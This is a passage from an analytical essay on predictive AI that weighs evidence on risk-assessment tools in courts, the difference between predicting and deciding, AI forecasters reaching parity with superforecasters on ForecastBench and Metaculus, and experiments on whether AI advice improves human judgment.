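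The best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to get, but the survey model still did no worse than the one using government records after the researchers adjusted for this. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. A model using only that answer scored 0.64, and most of the entries scored no higher. A court cannot rely on asking defendants whether they will turn up, because they have every reason to say yes.

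Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from chance. They simulated a population in which everyone's plans were known and fixed, leaving only luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. A model of this population scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how often contraception fails. Luck therefore sets a limit, but the real models scored far below it. Luck in jobs and relationships, which the simulation left out, might explain some of the gap, and missing information such as health records might explain more. The result fits the claim that births are hard to predict, but it does not show that much better predictions are impossible. The teams also worked in 2024, with language models much weaker than those of late 2026.

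Other recent studies are more encouraging about language models. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. But cognitive ability is a fairly stable trait and depends less on luck than an eviction does. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on life events written as sentences. They hope that what the model learned about people's lives in earlier training will make up for the small size of most long-running surveys. That could help in cases like Fragile Families, where data was scarce, but the Dutch language model did not win even with millions of records.

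### Compared with a judge

The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that somebody has to make these predictions anyway. A judge setting bail is already guessing whether the defendant will return to court. If the judge guesses badly, even a mediocre tool could do better.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinicians with simple statistical rules and found the rules usually did at least as well. More recently, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on bail cases from New York City. In their simulations, following the model's ranking could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, a defense of risk tools in Law360, argues that "No human being is an expert predictor."

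Narayanan's framing is weak against this objection. Murray, in *How to spot real value in AI*, reports him saying that criminal justice tools are less than 70% accurate, "only slightly more accurate than the flip of a coin". The useful comparison is with judges, because they are the courts' alternative to these tools.

Wang and colleagues cite a better comparison, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did, and a model with two pieces of information nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137. These results weaken the case for COMPAS, but they are much less of a problem for Meehl's position, because a rule with two inputs is the kind of simple rule he had in mind. Such a rule is also cheap, and a defendant can see how it works.

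A randomized trial is more troubling for defenders of predictive AI. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a pretrial tool's recommendation. The recommendation did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the tool's score alone, or made by a language model, would have been less accurate than the judge's.

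Although this does not refute Kleinberg's result, which concerns a different tool and a different court, it shows that algorithms do not automatically outperform judges. One possible reason, which *Man and machine* (2026) discusses, is that a judge can notice things about a case that are not in the tool's data.

Even a better prediction helps only if the judge uses it. The law professor Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that Kentucky's judges released more people when they first got a risk tool but drifted back to their old habits, and that more than half of the improvement had disappeared by early 2016. *Man and machine* concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

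### From a prediction to a decision

The critics' main reply to the objection is that an accurate prediction does not guarantee a good decision. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that some decisions need only a prediction. For example, you take an umbrella if it is going to rain, and taking it does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that they have not come across a social problem like this. A judge who sets a high bail may make the defendant more likely to reoffend, so the decision can change the outcome that was predicted.

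Liu and colleagues give the current version of this reply. They compare two ways of choosing whom to help. One picks the people most likely to have a bad outcome without help, and the other picks those for whom help would make the biggest difference. In their notation, Y(0) is a person's outcome without help, Y(1) the outcome with help, and X what the institution knows about the person. The first method uses the expected value of Y(0) given X, and the second uses the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0) given X.

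Suppose a court can phone one of two defendants before their hearings (the numbers are again invented). The first has a 60% chance of missing court, and a call would lower it to 58%. The second has a 30% chance, and a call would lower it to 10%. If the court calls the defendant with the higher risk score, it will call the first, even if the scores are perfectly accurate. That call would reduce the chance of a missed hearing by 2 percentage points, while calling the second defendant would reduce it by 20.

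I expect most readers to find this convincing, but it does not rule out prediction. Liu and colleagues accept that an institution may have good reasons to help the people at greatest risk, even if others would benefit more. Choosing people by how much they would benefit is also harder than choosing them by risk. Nobody can see how the same person would have fared both with and without help, so researchers need experiments or strong assumptions to estimate the difference.

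Liu and colleagues also report mixed results. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, a program that used data to guide student advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An early warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin seems to have had little or no effect. The Georgia State result is hard to reconcile with the book's flat claim that predictive AI "does not work today", although the advising itself, rather than the predictions, may account for most of the gain.

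Institutions can sometimes make decisions without prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries for goods such as college places and research grants, with a random draw among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They concede that lotteries would not suit bail, where they would rather help defendants get to court. The Appeal reports that text message reminders have cut missed court dates by as much as 25%, and courts can send them to every defendant without predicting who will miss a date.

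## Whether AI forecasters and advisers improve judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is unusual in this debate because events can prove it wrong. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made such predictions so that readers could later tell whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. If this one clearly failed, that would also count against their wider outlook.

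Their reason is that people already forecast about as well as possible. They accept that computers dominate chess, where slowness holds people back, but they think geopolitics contains a lot of "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves. In the extreme case of a fair coin, the best forecast is always 50%, and more intelligence can't improve its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) in the long run.

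*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, objects that people can't tell how random the world is when their understanding of it is limited. Researchers had plateaued at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%, so a human plateau need not be a natural limit. But the example is a poor guide to the limit in politics, because a given protein folds in much the same way every time, while an election happens only once.

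### Events without precedent

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can use the many small asteroid impacts to work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth, because they know how size and frequency are related, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which others have reason to trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

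The judgments also differ a great deal. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts and forecasting specialists spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that errors about rare events barely affect a forecaster's score. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and another, G, who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that F gets the better Brier score. They call G's kind of overestimate "simply empirically undetectable".

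That claim is too strong. In their example, F and G forecast different events, so luck in which events each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability p below 1%, where G's expected penalty is (0.01 − p)². About 80,000 shared questions would then be enough, of which only about 800 would be about these rare events. An AI forecaster could answer that many, but it would be harder to find hundreds of rare events that resemble extinction by AI.

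The 2024 essay is about human forecasters whose estimates governments use for guidance. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using such forecasts privately. Their argument can easily be extended to AI forecasters, which also have no track record on such events.

Recent experience supports doubts about forecasts of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, who have a proven record as some of the most accurate forecasters of public events, underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, that year. The AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that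 Aaronson wrote about in November settled one of these problems. These forecasts underestimated AI progress, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had suspected forecasters of exaggerating the danger from AI.

Most of the critics' other doubts, about replacing search and about scoring individuals, also apply to AI forecasters only by extension, but the 2025 prediction applies directly.

### The live tests

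In the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists barely beat chance at political forecasting (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock later identified the superforecasters and is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs an ongoing test called ForecastBench.

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half come from data series. One example is whether expected inflation will have risen by a certain date. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties.

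Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model in October 2025, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). Relative to always answering 50%, the superforecasters closed 68% of the gap to a perfect score and GPT-4.5 closed 60%. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation of their scores reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026.

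Parity came slightly sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. The gap between this system and the superforecasters had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time.

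The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Round | Bot team's score per question | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
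| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) reports the summer figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. The professionals' lead had a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than this. The bots' gain since spring was also too small to distinguish from luck.

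Only the best systems have reached this level. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Harford reports ForecastBench scores on an index where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. The best AI system scored 68.8 and the superforecasters 68.9, but language models with no special tuning scored just above 61, slightly below ordinary people at 62.8. Someone who asks a chatbot for a probability may therefore get a much worse forecast than the headlines suggest. Alexander, however, thinks general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialized ones.

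### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the ForecastBench result on several grounds. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound.

The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions every two weeks. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depended entirely on other models that linked the two sets of questions.

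The adjustment can matter a lot. By Harford's description of the index, the superforecasters' 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 (0.311 squared). Their score was 0.081 a year earlier, and they made no new forecasts in between, so presumably more questions had resolved and the adjustment had changed. The shift of about 0.016 is nearly as large as the earlier gap between them and GPT-4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

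Metaculus avoids this problem because its professionals and bots compete in the same season, so its result is the better evidence of parity. Because the two contests agree, ForecastBench's result is less likely to be a statistical accident. Good Judgment wrote that Metaculus's professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but that was not true of either round in 2026.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. It cites a randomized trial in which teams did better than individuals. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams.

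The test questions are another weakness. ForecastBench's market questions have included sports questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Metaculus's questions all resolve within a short time. Good results on these questions are weak evidence that AI can forecast events many years away or handle the messier problems that governments and companies bring to forecasters.

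Some models had also been copying market prices. ForecastBench showed them the current price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, matching them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying a good market produces accurate forecasts, but it only repeats what bettors have already predicted, and it doesn't help with questions that have no market. Bastani and colleagues discovered the copying themselves, and found that models without access to the prices were improving even faster, by 0.036 a year. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement did not say whether the newer systems also rely on market prices.

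Backtesting, which scores a forecaster on past events, can let it see information from after those events. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* tested a bot on 177 already decided Metaculus events. The bot's language model had training data only up to October 2023, and the developers limited its news searches by date. But a page with an old date may contain later edits, and a search engine may rank an article highly because of what happened afterwards. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid such leaks by asking about future events.

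Good Judgment's favorite piece of evidence is itself a backtest. The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on American interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward, and the AI did no better or worse. In explaining one forecast, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Any leak of the outcomes would have helped the AI, so its failure to beat the market is fairly convincing. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters were 100% sure of the September 2025 cut while the market put the probability in the low 90s. But a forecast of 92% for something that happens adds only 0.0064 to a Brier score, so one meeting can hardly show who forecasts better.

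### Whether the prediction is failing

Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. Under their theory, one would even expect a very good machine to reach parity, because if people are near the limit, AI will catch up with them and then stop improving.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. AI may never get far ahead of the best human forecasters, or it may keep improving until it does. For the first view, the paper cites Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports games and film takings. This may mean that little predictable error was left, though the markets and models could also have missed the same things. Both views fit the results so far.

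Critics who think the prediction is failing point to how quickly AI forecasters have improved. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, written before the July results, called the prediction baseless and said evidence was already overturning it. It cited a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027, and AI seems to have done so on ForecastBench about a year earlier than projected. By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

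Part of the case for AI forecasters comes from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, with the summer cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to competing with the best forecasters, after arguing a year earlier that they could not. De Neufville works with Preseen, but cautions that the tournaments are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

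A startup founder told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believes the claim. Profits like that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that people are near the limit of how well events can be predicted, but the example may be unrepresentative because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it.

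de Neufville gives a better reason to expect AI to move ahead. In half an hour a model can do research that would take a person a week. For one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. If people make mistakes because they lack the time to read such things, those mistakes are not irreducible.

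The prediction is ambiguous because a human team could use the same software. If "simple automated tools" include an AI forecaster, the team can always match the AI by copying it, and the prediction can hardly fail. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor's habit of comparing AI with people who use AI. If the tools are limited to something like a spreadsheet or a program that averages forecasts, the prediction could well fail within a few years.

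### From a forecast to advice

People making a decision usually need to know what would happen under each option. About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

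Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. A weak economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so their victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. The Institute is studying this with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do with an election.

People also have to use the advice well, and experiments on this have mixed results. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Some could consult a GPT-4-Turbo assistant prompted to forecast like a superforecaster. Others got a version prompted to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had an older model that gave no forecasts. The two GPT-4-Turbo assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28%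 over the control group.

This early result comes from only six questions and a model that is now far out of date. One unusual question also strongly affected the results. Without it, the good assistant raised accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%.

Simple averaging may explain why even the flawed assistant helped. Suppose a person's forecast is 60%, an assistant's is 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. If the person moves to 75%, halfway between the two, the score is 0.0625. People can therefore forecast better by moving toward a second opinion, without understanding the question any better. The study shows that assistance improved people's forecasts, but it does not show that their judgment was better once the assistant was gone.

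Accurate systems can also fail to help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. The people using the models often left out important details and did not always recognize a good suggestion.

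Those models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the result shows why a system's test score cannot replace an experiment with its users. It also complicates Shah and Bender's case for search, since the control group, many of whom used search engines, did no better.

*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) tested something closer to Shah and Bender's main concern. In seven experiments, more than 10,000 participants learned about a topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read summaries put in less effort and wrote shorter, less original advice, which other people were less willing to follow. The difference appeared even when both groups saw the same facts, and people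 still felt they had learned less when the summary included links.

This is the best experimental support for the claim that people lose something when they are given ready-made answers, even correct ones, but it is not evidence that the summaries led to worse decisions. A gardener who only wants to know when to plant tomatoes may be happy to learn less and finish sooner.

Harford similarly argues that working out a forecast can be worth as much as the forecast itself. A scenario-planning exercise, for example, makes experts and decision makers think through possible futures together. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization, presumably because good forecasting requires an open mind. People who only read an AI system's probability do not get that practice.
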